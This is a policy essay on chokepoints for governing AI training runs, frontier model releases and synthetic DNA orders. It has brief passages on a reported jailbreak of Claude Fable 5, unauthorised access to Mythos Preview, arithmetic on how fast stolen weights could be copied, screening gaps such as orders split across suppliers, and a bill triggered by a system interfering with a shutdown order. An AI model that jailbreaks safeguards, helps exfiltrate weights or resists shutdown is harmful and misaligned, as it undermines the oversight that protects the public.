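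A constant g is a doubtful assumption. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations, and found that the biggest improvements help large runs much more than small ones. At around 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the innovations they tested gave a gain of only about eightfold over an older design. Extrapolating the same trends to 10²³ FLOP implies a gain of more than 20,000-fold, though Epoch AI points out that the experiments stopped at 10¹⁸, five orders of magnitude lower. If the finding holds, small developers benefit less from progress than the formula suggests, and the cost of an ability will fall more slowly as it approaches their scale.

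The error could also go the other way, because AI systems now do some of the research that raises g. Tadepalli asks whether this progress could become self-sustaining, accelerating even if the supply of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. It did in 49 per cent of his simulations, though he warns against reading that figure as a probability. The largest source of uncertainty was the rate of efficiency progress itself. A regulator who takes two years to revise a limit can cope with a g of 3, but probably no rulemaking could keep up with a g that was rising quickly.

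The largest training runs have grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. A fixed limit therefore covers more models every year, even as it also misses more. When *Certified Safe* appeared in 2024, no model had crossed 10²⁶ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 81 models above that level by the end of 2028, and 165 above Europe's threshold of 10²⁵.

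The AI Act requires the Commission to update its limit when technology makes this necessary, but gives no formula for doing so. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pressed for a higher figure to spare their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although tens of models were about to exceed the limit. The limit was still 10²⁵ in September.

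The limit is hard to set partly because people want to use it for two purposes. An authority that wants to examine each new frontier model should raise the limit as the frontier moves, or its staff will receive too many applications for unremarkable models. But to keep a particular ability out of circulation, it has to lower the limit. If g is 3, the gap between the right limits for these two purposes widens 15-fold every year.

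MIRI has the second job in mind, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes what it would involve. At a g of 3, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed about 1,000 in 2024, so inspectors must either monitor far more chips over time or monitor very widely from the start. MIRI's treaty would also restrict research into more efficient training. Critics reply that this means policing ideas and general-purpose hardware, which nuclear inspectors have never had to do on such a scale. Supporters think stopping industrial-scale research would be enough, since individuals working alone would make slow progress. I find it hard to say who is right, because nobody knows how much of g depends on experiments that only large companies can afford.

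### Computation outside the count

Some developers need much less training because they build on an existing model. In distillation, a small "student" model learns from the outputs of a larger "teacher". DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI cites, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with about 3 per cent of the training computation. At that ratio, a teacher trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would have a student that needed only 3 × 10²⁴, which is below every general limit in the laws above. The ratio may not hold at that scale, since DistilBERT is tiny by current standards. A student can also match its teacher on a benchmark but do worse on other work. Still, at least some legislators took the possibility seriously, because the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5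 million.

Developers can also get more out of a model after training by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues gave a coding model a set of real software problems. It solved 15.9 per cent of them with one attempt each, and produced at least one correct solution for 56 per cent with 250 attempts each. The model had no further training between the two tests, so its FLOP count for legal purposes was the same in both.

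In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) finds that none of the European, American or British regimes attaches any duty to this kind of computation. The omission matters more for a user with one hard problem, who may find the cost of extra attempts small, than for a company with millions of customers, whose costs add up quickly. The method also works best where a computer can check the answers, as with software. A user with 250 candidate answers to a biology question may have no quick way to tell which is right.

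Training no longer has to happen in one place. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates two developments that people often confuse. In distributed training, one company spreads a run over several of its own data centres, as Google and OpenAI have done. This makes the run harder to recognise from outside, but the regulator can still contact the company. In decentralised training, volunteers or small firms pool their chips over the internet, and there may be nobody in charge who could apply for a licence or obey an order to stop.

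Decentralised runs are still small. The largest reported up to March 2026 trained Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. The formula gives 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP for that run, or about 0.5% of 10²⁶. A more immediate worry is that a company could divide its work between several cloud providers or countries so that none of them sees a reportable run. Banks face the same problem when customers split up large deposits, and they can deal with it only by sharing information.

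### The first dangerous model and the later ones

The leading developers still need huge clusters. They use efficiency gains to make better models, and their training runs keep growing. Meta's Hyperion data centre should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, and Epoch AI finds that a site of a gigawatt or more takes about two years to build. If a dangerous ability first appears in a frontier model, an authority will know well in advance which companies might produce it and where.

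Licensing could then delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Suppose the first model with that ability costs $500 million to train, and that many more groups could afford $5 million. Chips give about 49 per cent more performance per dollar each year, according to Epoch AI. If the compute needed to train such a model also falls by a factor of g each year, the cost falls by a factor of 1.49g a year. It would reach $5 million in 3.1 years if g is 3, and in 1.7 years if g is 10. Governments could use those years to patch software, stockpile vaccines or prepare in other ways for the particular danger.

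The real interval may be shorter, because most people who want an ability will never have to train a model to get it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year, through open-weight models that somebody else has paid to train. A training licence can affect those models only if it also covers their developers, many of whom are in China.

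The argument also assumes that the largest models become dangerous first. This is a reasonable assumption for general abilities such as planning a cyberattack. It is weaker for biology, where a specialised model might matter more than a large one, and weaker still if the danger comes from new tools or further training that someone adds to an old model. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly or distributed training advanced. Both have happened to some extent since he wrote that in 2024.

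### The six tests for training runs

| Test | A run at the frontier | A later run that reaches the same ability |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | They can see the data centre, but not easily what it is doing | Less easily every year |
| Can an authority withhold it? | Yes, through chip suppliers and cloud companies | Only if small clusters need permission too |
| Can an authority count it? | Roughly, if developers report honestly | Roughly, but the count leaves out much of what makes the model capable |
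| Do few parties do it? | Yes, perhaps ten companies | No |
| Does it lack substitutes? | Largely, for reaching a new ability first | No, since distillation or a downloaded model may do |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Yes, because so few runs are this large | No, because the limit would have to cover a great deal of ordinary work |

Nuclear inspectors have never faced anything like the second column. If bomb designs improved as fast as training methods do when g is 3, the inspectors' threshold of 8 kg of plutonium would fall to 33 grams in five years, far below the measurement error at a large reprocessing plant.

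## Government approval of model releases

Officials can test a finished model before licensing its release, whereas they have to base a training licence largely on predictions. In 2026 the United States government began to decide when companies could release their most capable models, although Congress had never authorised it to license AI. Its chokepoint was a few companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

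These companies mostly sell hosted models, which run on the company's servers, so customers don't receive the weights. The company can cut off one customer, or all of them, within minutes. Nvidia cannot cut off access to a chip it has sold, and nobody can cut off access to an open-weight model after people have downloaded it.

### From Mythos to the August framework

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the general public, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software. No law required the company to withhold it. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI is changing biological and nuclear risks; governance must change accordingly* that companies usually learn of serious risks long before governments can respond. That is a good reason for officials to want to see new models early.

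President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June that asked developers to show the government powerful new models before releasing them. *The Fable Fiasco*, an essay from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that the White House had planned a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days after industry leaders argued that a longer one would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. The order made the review voluntary and stated that it did not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

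Ten days later, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5, launched three days earlier, or its sister model Mythos 5. The requirement applied to foreign nationals wherever they were, including Anthropic's own employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed it in a letter sent at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, and Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so by midnight it had switched off both models for everyone.

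Amazon had told officials that it could "jailbreak" the technology, or bypass the controls that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Officials believed Amazon's findings proved there was a danger to national security. Anthropic replied that the method mostly involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that it had found only minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The R Street Institute adds that the same method worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which stayed on sale. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions, according to *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

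The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes how the department let Anthropic restore access for certain trusted partners on 26 June. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 the same day, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. It had planned an open launch and said it had changed the plan at the government's request. Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic on 30 June, after 18 days. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6.

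The administration finished its framework for voluntary reviews in early August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*) but did not publish it. In September a coalition from the left and the right asked for its release. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the big developers had read it by then, but the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) could not establish which models it covered or whether companies could still share models with other governments.

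### Is an answer an export?

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS, Commerce's export office, can use to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote in Lawfare that export law gave the government at least a plausible case, which he thought it had lacked when it tried to label Anthropic a risk to the Pentagon's supply chain.

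The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. Commerce cited a regulation about military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but its letter covered foreigners of every nationality and identified no military-intelligence use. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

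The main dispute is over whether a customer who uses a model receives controlled technology. Export law treats the release of such technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. An engineer who handles model weights has probably received the technology, but a customer sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that potential access to technology does not count as a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

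Commerce could reply that developers abroad can reproduce a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. But the rule on releases to foreigners inside the country exempts object code, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct source code from it. Rozenshtein also suggests that a particular answer could be controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. That might justify blocking some answers about weapons, but the letter restricted two whole models.

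Commerce would have had a clearer legal route if the administration had kept the AI Diffusion Rule, which put model weights on the list of controlled items. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June, and Lutnick withdrew the letter a week later. The courts may therefore never decide whether a model's answer counts as an export.

The R Street Institute objects more broadly that "export controls can only function where physical chokepoints exist." An inspector can look for a chip by its serial number, but a cloud provider may know only a customer's email address. A foreigner can disguise their location, and an American can forward a model's answers to anyone. The events of June support only part of this objection. The government got two models withdrawn worldwide in a few hours, far faster than anyone could recover smuggled chips, but it failed to separate foreign users from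 American ones. If Anthropic had been given more than 90 minutes, it could have begun checking identities as banks do, though Americans could still have passed answers on.

### Voluntary review or licensing?

Adam Conner argues in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. He says no single step created a licensing system, but the steps together let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Just after the government forced a competitor's models offline, officials asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, and the company waited for approval before the broad launch.

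Evidence also supports the government's account. The June order describes both of its main programmes as voluntary, and OpenAI itself described a government request. Officials said the controls on Anthropic were an emergency measure against two models, imposed only "after begging them for hours to work with us". David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, called the issue serious but said Anthropic should be able to resolve it easily. According to an analysis on the legal site Just Security, the order created no duty to seek permission, and courts would quickly block such a duty if it had no basis in a statute.

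The government is right about the wording of the order, but Conner has the better case about what happened afterwards. Anthropic needed a licence for 18 days, and any developer that turns down a request now knows how quickly the Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement. Nobody outside the negotiations knows how much this threat influenced OpenAI, which may also have wanted good relations with a large customer.

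The system also lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to applicants. Developers in June 2026 had even less guidance than applicants had under the encryption rules in *Bernstein*. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to win approval. The AI newsletter Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the result the worst version of a licensing system, because the government had acted after the launch and without agreed tests.

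Secrecy makes abuse easier too. Conner imagines a president giving one party's campaign early access to a model before an election, or holding back a company while letting a competitor his family has invested in go ahead. Nobody has shown that either happened, but in February President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, after the company refused to loosen contract terms against domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the June letter was a response to safety concerns or to that earlier dispute.

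Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to consider giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override.

*From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), by the assessment firm Stratfor, warns that the restrictions could slow American developers and help Chinese ones sell their models abroad. A foreign hospital or bank that lost Fable 5 overnight has a reason to choose a supplier whose models the US government cannot block. The harm depends on how often access is cut off. A predictable 30-day wait before launch would disrupt customers much less than the sudden loss of a model they already use.

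### Bills in Congress and other plans

In the House on 23 July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). In November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned policy outline with no legal force, set out a third approach. None of the three would require developers to get government permission before an ordinary release.

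| Proposal | Whom it covers | Continuing duties | Government's emergency power |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties on those that also exceed revenue and spending limits | Publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year; the very largest also need assessments by licensed organisations | Suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
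| AI Kill Switch Act | Companies earning at least $500 million a year from a hosted system that took more than $100 million of computing to develop | Keep the ability to shut the system down, and report incidents within 15 days | Order a shutdown or a milder step after an incident |
| November framework | Companies developing the most advanced models | Admit federal examiners, who check safeguards against the model's hazard level | None described |

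The FRONTIER Act would create a licence for the organisations that assess developers, not for the developers themselves. Commerce could revoke it if an assessor lost its independence from the industry or its methods became obsolete. The legislative tracking service BillTrack50 notes that the bill would also override state laws that place new duties on developers in the same areas.

The standard the assessors would apply may be weaker than it sounds. Under it, a developer's precautions are adequate if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster. The expected loss is $5 billion a year, so on a simple reading the model passes. Many people would still reject that trade-off, particularly those who would bear the loss without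 sharing in the profit.

Under the bill, Commerce could raise the limit of 10²⁶ operations as frontier models use more compute, but it could not lower the limit if training a model with a particular ability comes to take less compute.

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could act only after an incident, such as at least ten deaths, $100 million in damage, or a system interfering with an order to shut it down. Amazon's jailbreak report would probably not have qualified. A company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider an order, and the department would have five days to respond. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court. It would have to obey in the meantime, because defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

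The bill sets its size limit in dollars rather than FLOP. If an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent and runs at 40 per cent efficiency, $100 million buys about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to the limits in other laws. As computing gets cheaper, the equivalent limit in FLOP will rise without anyone amending the law.

The November framework borrows most directly from nuclear regulation. The Department of Energy sorts its nuclear facilities into three levels by whether an accident could do serious harm beyond the site, elsewhere on the site, or only close by. Its analysts start with the amount of radioactive material in the building. The framework would give the national laboratories, the standards agency NIST and several security and health agencies six months to write similar levels for AI, covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would require its own safeguards,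 much as a laboratory needs stronger containment for Ebola than for a common cold virus.

The idea of matching safeguards to hazards transfers well to AI, but the method of measuring hazards does not. Plutonium in a vault stays equally dangerous until somebody moves it, whereas a model can become more dangerous when a user gives it new tools or better prompts. Its hazard level would have to be based on tests of what it can do, and a test can miss an ability the model has. The framework addresses this by placing examiners inside the companies, as the government already does at large banks and nuclear power stations. They could repeat the tests while developers are still building the model.

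The Senate has considered something closer to a licence. In September, senators from both parties were preparing a bill (Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026) that would give developers a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). A month later Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which include federal testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

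Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Microsoft can afford such tests more easily than a new company can, which is a reason to examine the details of its proposal but not to dismiss it. In Britain, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), from the House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, says the gaps in regulation include the lack of legal powers to get access to a model or to stop one.

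### Regulating the developer

A release licence does not cover a dangerous model that a company uses itself but never releases. To address this, Dean Ball, a policy writer, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, proposed regulating large developers as companies, much as governments supervise large banks, instead of attaching the rules to each model, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. A company might come under supervision when it spends, say, $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

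The supervisor could then examine how the company protects its weights, what its staff do with unreleased models and whether its managers act on warnings. It would not have to decide whether a revised model counts as a new one, and a developer could not escape supervision by making a powerful model with less training. Small companies would stay outside the system unless their spending grew.

The FRONTIER Act adopts part of this idea. Under the bill, a "large" developer is a company that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and, over three years, has spent at least $1 billion on AI and taken in more than $50 million in revenue. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds rise to $10 billion in spending and $5 billion in revenue. The revenue test has the same weakness as New York's, since it exempts a company with nothing to sell, which a test based only on spending would include.

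Supervising developers works best while the most dangerous models are also the most expensive to build. Like supervision, a release licence would miss students who modify an open-weight model, and it would give the American government little power over a company in Beijing.

### How much time a release licence buys

A refusal keeps an ability from the public only until somebody else releases a model that has it. The longest useful delay is therefore roughly the gap between the best American models and the best open-weight ones, most of which are Chinese. Epoch AI put the average gap between American and Chinese models at seven months, with a range of four to 14. In May 2026 IAPS's *After Mythos*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, put China seven to eight months behind. If the clock started with the announcement of Mythos Preview on 7 April, the figures work out as follows:

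| Gap | When an open equivalent would be due | Share of the gap taken up by a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | Early August 2026 | 25 per cent |
| 7 months | Early November 2026 | 14 per cent |
| 8 months | Early December 2026 | 12 per cent |
| 14 months | Early June 2027 | 7 per cent |

The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, 211 days after the Mythos announcement. A month later, Kimi led the open-weight models on an index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. The date fits a seven-month gap, but it doesn't show that Kimi can attack software as well as Mythos Preview. The gap on general tests may also be shorter or longer than the gap in a particular skill.

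Although no American licence required it, Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, The Next Web reported in October. The previous version had scored 33 per cent, so the improvement between versions was several times larger than the reduction from removing the material. Anyone who downloads the weights can try to train the missing knowledge back in.

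A release licence could delay wide access to a dangerous ability by perhaps half a year, if officials refused permission for that long. The delays of 2026 were much shorter: 18 days for Fable 5, and 12 days between OpenAI's limited launch and the government's approval. These delays also had less effect than they seem to, because developers sometimes restrict access voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview before the government acted. A licence therefore makes the most difference when the developer is less careful than the regulator.

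A delay can still be useful if companies that maintain widely used software have the model in the meantime. They could spend seven months using it to find and repair flaws in their software before attackers get a similar tool. Restricting access may also lengthen that period, since competitors cannot distil a model without querying it. Both benefits shrink if many trusted partners have access and one of them is careless.

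*Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that in April an unauthorised group reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic began its limited release. The group was able to use the model, but there are no reports that it copied the weights. Anthropic could block an intruder of that kind, but it could not have recalled stolen weights.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, fills about one terabyte. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, a thief could copy it in a little over two hours. If the servers that hold the weights could send out no more than one megabyte a second, the theft would take more than 11 days, which would give the company a fair chance of noticing it. Each server could still do its ordinary work under that limit, because text answers are so small. The thief would then need hardware to run the model, but a single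 server with eight H200 chips has enough memory to hold it, at about 1.1 terabytes. Chip controls would limit how many copies a thief could run at once, but they wouldn't stop the thief from running one.

IAPS wants the National Security Agency to help developers and data centres detect such threats, and recommends a small trial of more secure ways to run models. A licensing authority could make this kind of protection a condition of release. Foreign governments may want the weights of an American model most while it is still under review, so developers would need to have the protection in place before they submit the model.

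Open-weight releases call for a different decision from hosted ones because officials cannot undo them later. The British committee therefore asks for stronger safeguards before an "irreversible release". The AI Kill Switch Act would not help, since it covers only companies that provide access to a system they operate. An American licence for open-weight models could stop American companies from publishing dangerous ones, but customers could still download the Chinese model Kimi.

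### The six tests for model releases

| Test | A hosted frontier model | Open or stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders detect it? | Yes once it is on sale, but not if the company uses it only internally | They can see a publication but not private copies |
| Can its holders withhold it? | Yes, even after release | Only until the first outsider has a copy |
| Can an authority count it? | It can count models and accounts, but has to test for danger | No |
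| Do few parties supply it? | Yes, about three American companies lead | Few can train a leading model, but anyone can pass one on |
| Does it lack substitutes? | For about seven months, judging by the average gap | No |
| Can controls spare ordinary uses? | Partly, if trusted users keep access and others wait a short time | No, because nobody can limit what a downloaded model does |

A hosted model does better than plutonium on the second test. The Commerce Department ended worldwide access to two models with one letter, while an inspector who loses track of plutonium has to find it. A power this easy to use needs stricter rules about who may use it and on what evidence, and Congress has not yet written them.

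## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

The design of a gene is a file that people can copy as easily as a model's weights, but it cannot infect anyone unless someone first turns it into DNA. Most laboratories pay a company to do that. Synthesis screening means checking each order, and the customer who placed it, before the company makes or ships the DNA. It is the main candidate for a chokepoint in biotechnology.

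DNA is a chain of four kinds of chemical unit, called bases or nucleotides, and their order carries the genetic information. A researcher enters a sequence on a supplier's website and receives the DNA in a vial by post. Some suppliers charge only 7 to 9 cents a base, according to The Counterfactual's *AI Can Already Evade DNA Synthesis Screening* (2026), a blog post about American screening law. Laboratories use synthetic DNA to develop vaccines, gene therapies and diagnostic tests.

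Scientists can also build some viruses from synthetic DNA, as one team did with poliovirus in 2002. The materials cost $300,000 then and would cost less than $1,000 now, according to *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), which staff of the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. No one is known to have used synthetic DNA to make a biological weapon.

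An attacker would also need laboratory skill. Sentinel Bio helped fund a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks, and some of the novices had access to AI models from mid-2025. The models did not help much with the full set of tasks needed to make a virus, though novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks. Today's models are far stronger, so the trial is little reassurance about what novices could do with AI in 2026.

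### About 200 suppliers

Roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA. According to IFP, 33 per cent of them are in China, 25 per cent in the United States and 11 per cent in the European Union. That is far more suppliers than for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only one company sells, but rules in those three jurisdictions could reach nearly 70 per cent of them. The difficulty of the work also keeps most newcomers out, because long sequences need elaborate chemistry and quality control to keep errors rare.

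The market for short pieces, called oligonucleotides or oligos, is more scattered. It has up to five times as many manufacturers, or perhaps 1,000.

Sentinel Bio and its research partners assessed more than 200 other points where someone could intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, before settling on DNA. They preferred DNA partly because nearly every way of engineering a dangerous pathogen requires it, and partly because a DNA order contains the sequence the customer wants, whereas a pipette could be for anything. Sentinel Bio funds work on screening, so it has a stake in this conclusion. But *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) also describes synthesis as the key chokepoint, because it is where a digital sequence becomes physical material.

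### How a supplier checks an order

A careful supplier handles an order in five steps:

1. It verifies the customer's identity and looks for a legitimate reason to want the DNA, for example by checking the customer's institution, publications and presence on sanctions lists.
2. Software compares the order with sequences of concern, which contribute to the danger of a pathogen or toxin.
3. If the software finds a match, a specialist decides whether it matters.
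4. The supplier ships the order, asks the customer for more information, or refuses. It reports suspicious orders to the authorities.
5. It keeps a record, so that investigators can later trace the DNA or notice a pattern.

The second step is cheap, and free software exists for it, but it still requires judgement about what to look for, because a dangerous microbe shares many genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 American framework required software to examine every stretch of 200 bases in an order (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, *Providers*, 2025). It allowed suppliers to exempt sequences that came from a listed pathogen but posed no known risk.

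Human review developed from a disagreement about how much to leave to software. Around 2010, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, the federal government proposed to flag an order automatically if its closest match in a database was a sequence of concern, while the big suppliers had a person read the whole list of matches. The government's rule was easier to apply consistently, but the closest match can be misleading.

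Checking customers costs more than checking sequences. IFP cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with help from AI. The AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so for a new customer who orders once, the human check would add 7 to 20 per cent to the price and the AI-assisted check less than 2 per cent. A supplier that skips the check saves this money, and if somebody misuses its DNA, investigators may never trace it to the supplier.

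### From voluntary screening to the policy of November 2026

Suppliers of synthetic DNA began to screen orders in the 2000s, before any government told them to. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. In 2006 a Guardian journalist bought a modified fragment of smallpox DNA by post, and the supplier had not screened it because it was so short. Leading suppliers later formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agreed on common checks. The US health department issued voluntary guidance in 2010 and broadened it in 2023.

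The Biden administration then issued a framework in 2024 that required scientists with federal funding to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that declared they screened orders. The minimum length of sequence to be screened was to fall from 200 bases to 50 in October 2026, according to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but the office took 18 months.

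The replacement, which the White House issued on 5 November 2026, still ties screening to research funding but no longer relies on suppliers' own assurances that they comply. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation, describes the main terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences, directly or through another recipient, must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and benchtop synthesizers from an approved "Adherent Supplier". To qualify, a supplier must screen orders of 50 or more bases with approved software, verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

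The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will do most of the technical work. It will write the screening standards, maintain the list of sequences of concern, verify the software and send test orders to see whether suppliers catch them. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, as CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains.

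Recipients who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending on 11 October 2027.

For a supplier that wants federally funded customers, a place on the list works much like a licence. But suppliers don't need permission to sell DNA to anyone else. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* cites an estimate that federally funded organisations make up about three quarters of American customers. The other quarter matters more than its size suggests, because someone planning an attack is unlikely to seek federal funding. The policy will stop such a person only if suppliers that qualify for the list also screen their private customers, and NTI points out that they are not required to.

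### Three critics of the new policy

Three biosecurity specialists gave their views to the journal Science, and 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported them in Chinese. All three support screening.

Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) expects the policy to make misuse harder, but finds some of its key terms vague. He worries about the 50-base minimum because short pieces can be joined into longer ones, perhaps without any one supplier seeing the whole. A lower minimum would help only if the software could handle shorter pieces, which reveal less about their purpose. IFP says that one free tool, SecureDNA, can screen pieces as short as 30 bases with few false alarms. Suppliers would still need to share information to recognise a pattern across their orders, and work on a clearing house for this has only just begun.

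Esvelt also objects that the rule covers only federally funded researchers, though he hopes suppliers will extend their checks to every customer. He expects much more work for university biosafety staff.

The policy's legal duty applies only in the United States, as Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out, but it can also affect how foreign suppliers screen orders. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American customers buy 30 to 40 per cent of the world's synthetic DNA, and foreign suppliers who want to keep those customers must meet American standards. They think American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. They assume that the rules cover the whole American market, but the November policy does not. Still, IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted a better screening tool under the earlier framework so that its customers could qualify for American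 grants.

Gronvall's other objection is harder to answer. Scientists can alter DNA they already have in many ways without ordering a long sequence, and screening does nothing about those. She calls screening one measure among many and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparations, which would also help against natural epidemics. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) similarly treats screening as one part of prevention and has separate chapters on detecting an outbreak, tracing its source and responding to it.

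Drew Endy of Stanford University calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but he worries that NIST may not be able to do so much so quickly without assured funding. The policy makes NIST's duties "subject to the availability of funding". If the standards come late, suppliers will have none to meet in the meantime.

### Laws that would cover everyone

Several governments have gone further, or are considering it:

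| Measure | Whom it binds | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US policy of November 2026 | Recipients of federal life sciences funding | Loss of funding, ineligible for up to five years | In force in stages until October 2027 |
| US Senate bill S.3741 | Suppliers, including sellers of benchtop machines | $500,000 for individuals, $750,000 for organisations | In committee |
| California's AB 1864 | Suppliers and machine makers who produce or sell in the state | $5,000 a day | Signed on 30 September 2026 |
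| EU Biotech Act | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | 5 per cent of annual global revenue | Proposed in December 2025, adoption likely in 2027 |
| UK guidance of October 2024 | Nobody, since it is voluntary | None | Published; the government has called mandatory screening a priority |

Republican Tom Cotton and Democrat Amy Klobuchar introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (S.3741) in the U.S. Senate in January 2026. It would direct the Commerce Department to require suppliers to screen orders, whether or not their customers receive federal funding. The Counterfactual supports the bill but notes that it permits but does not require a central system for spotting related orders at different suppliers.

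NTI wants Congress to merge S.3741 with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and pass the result early in the Congress that begins in January 2027. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

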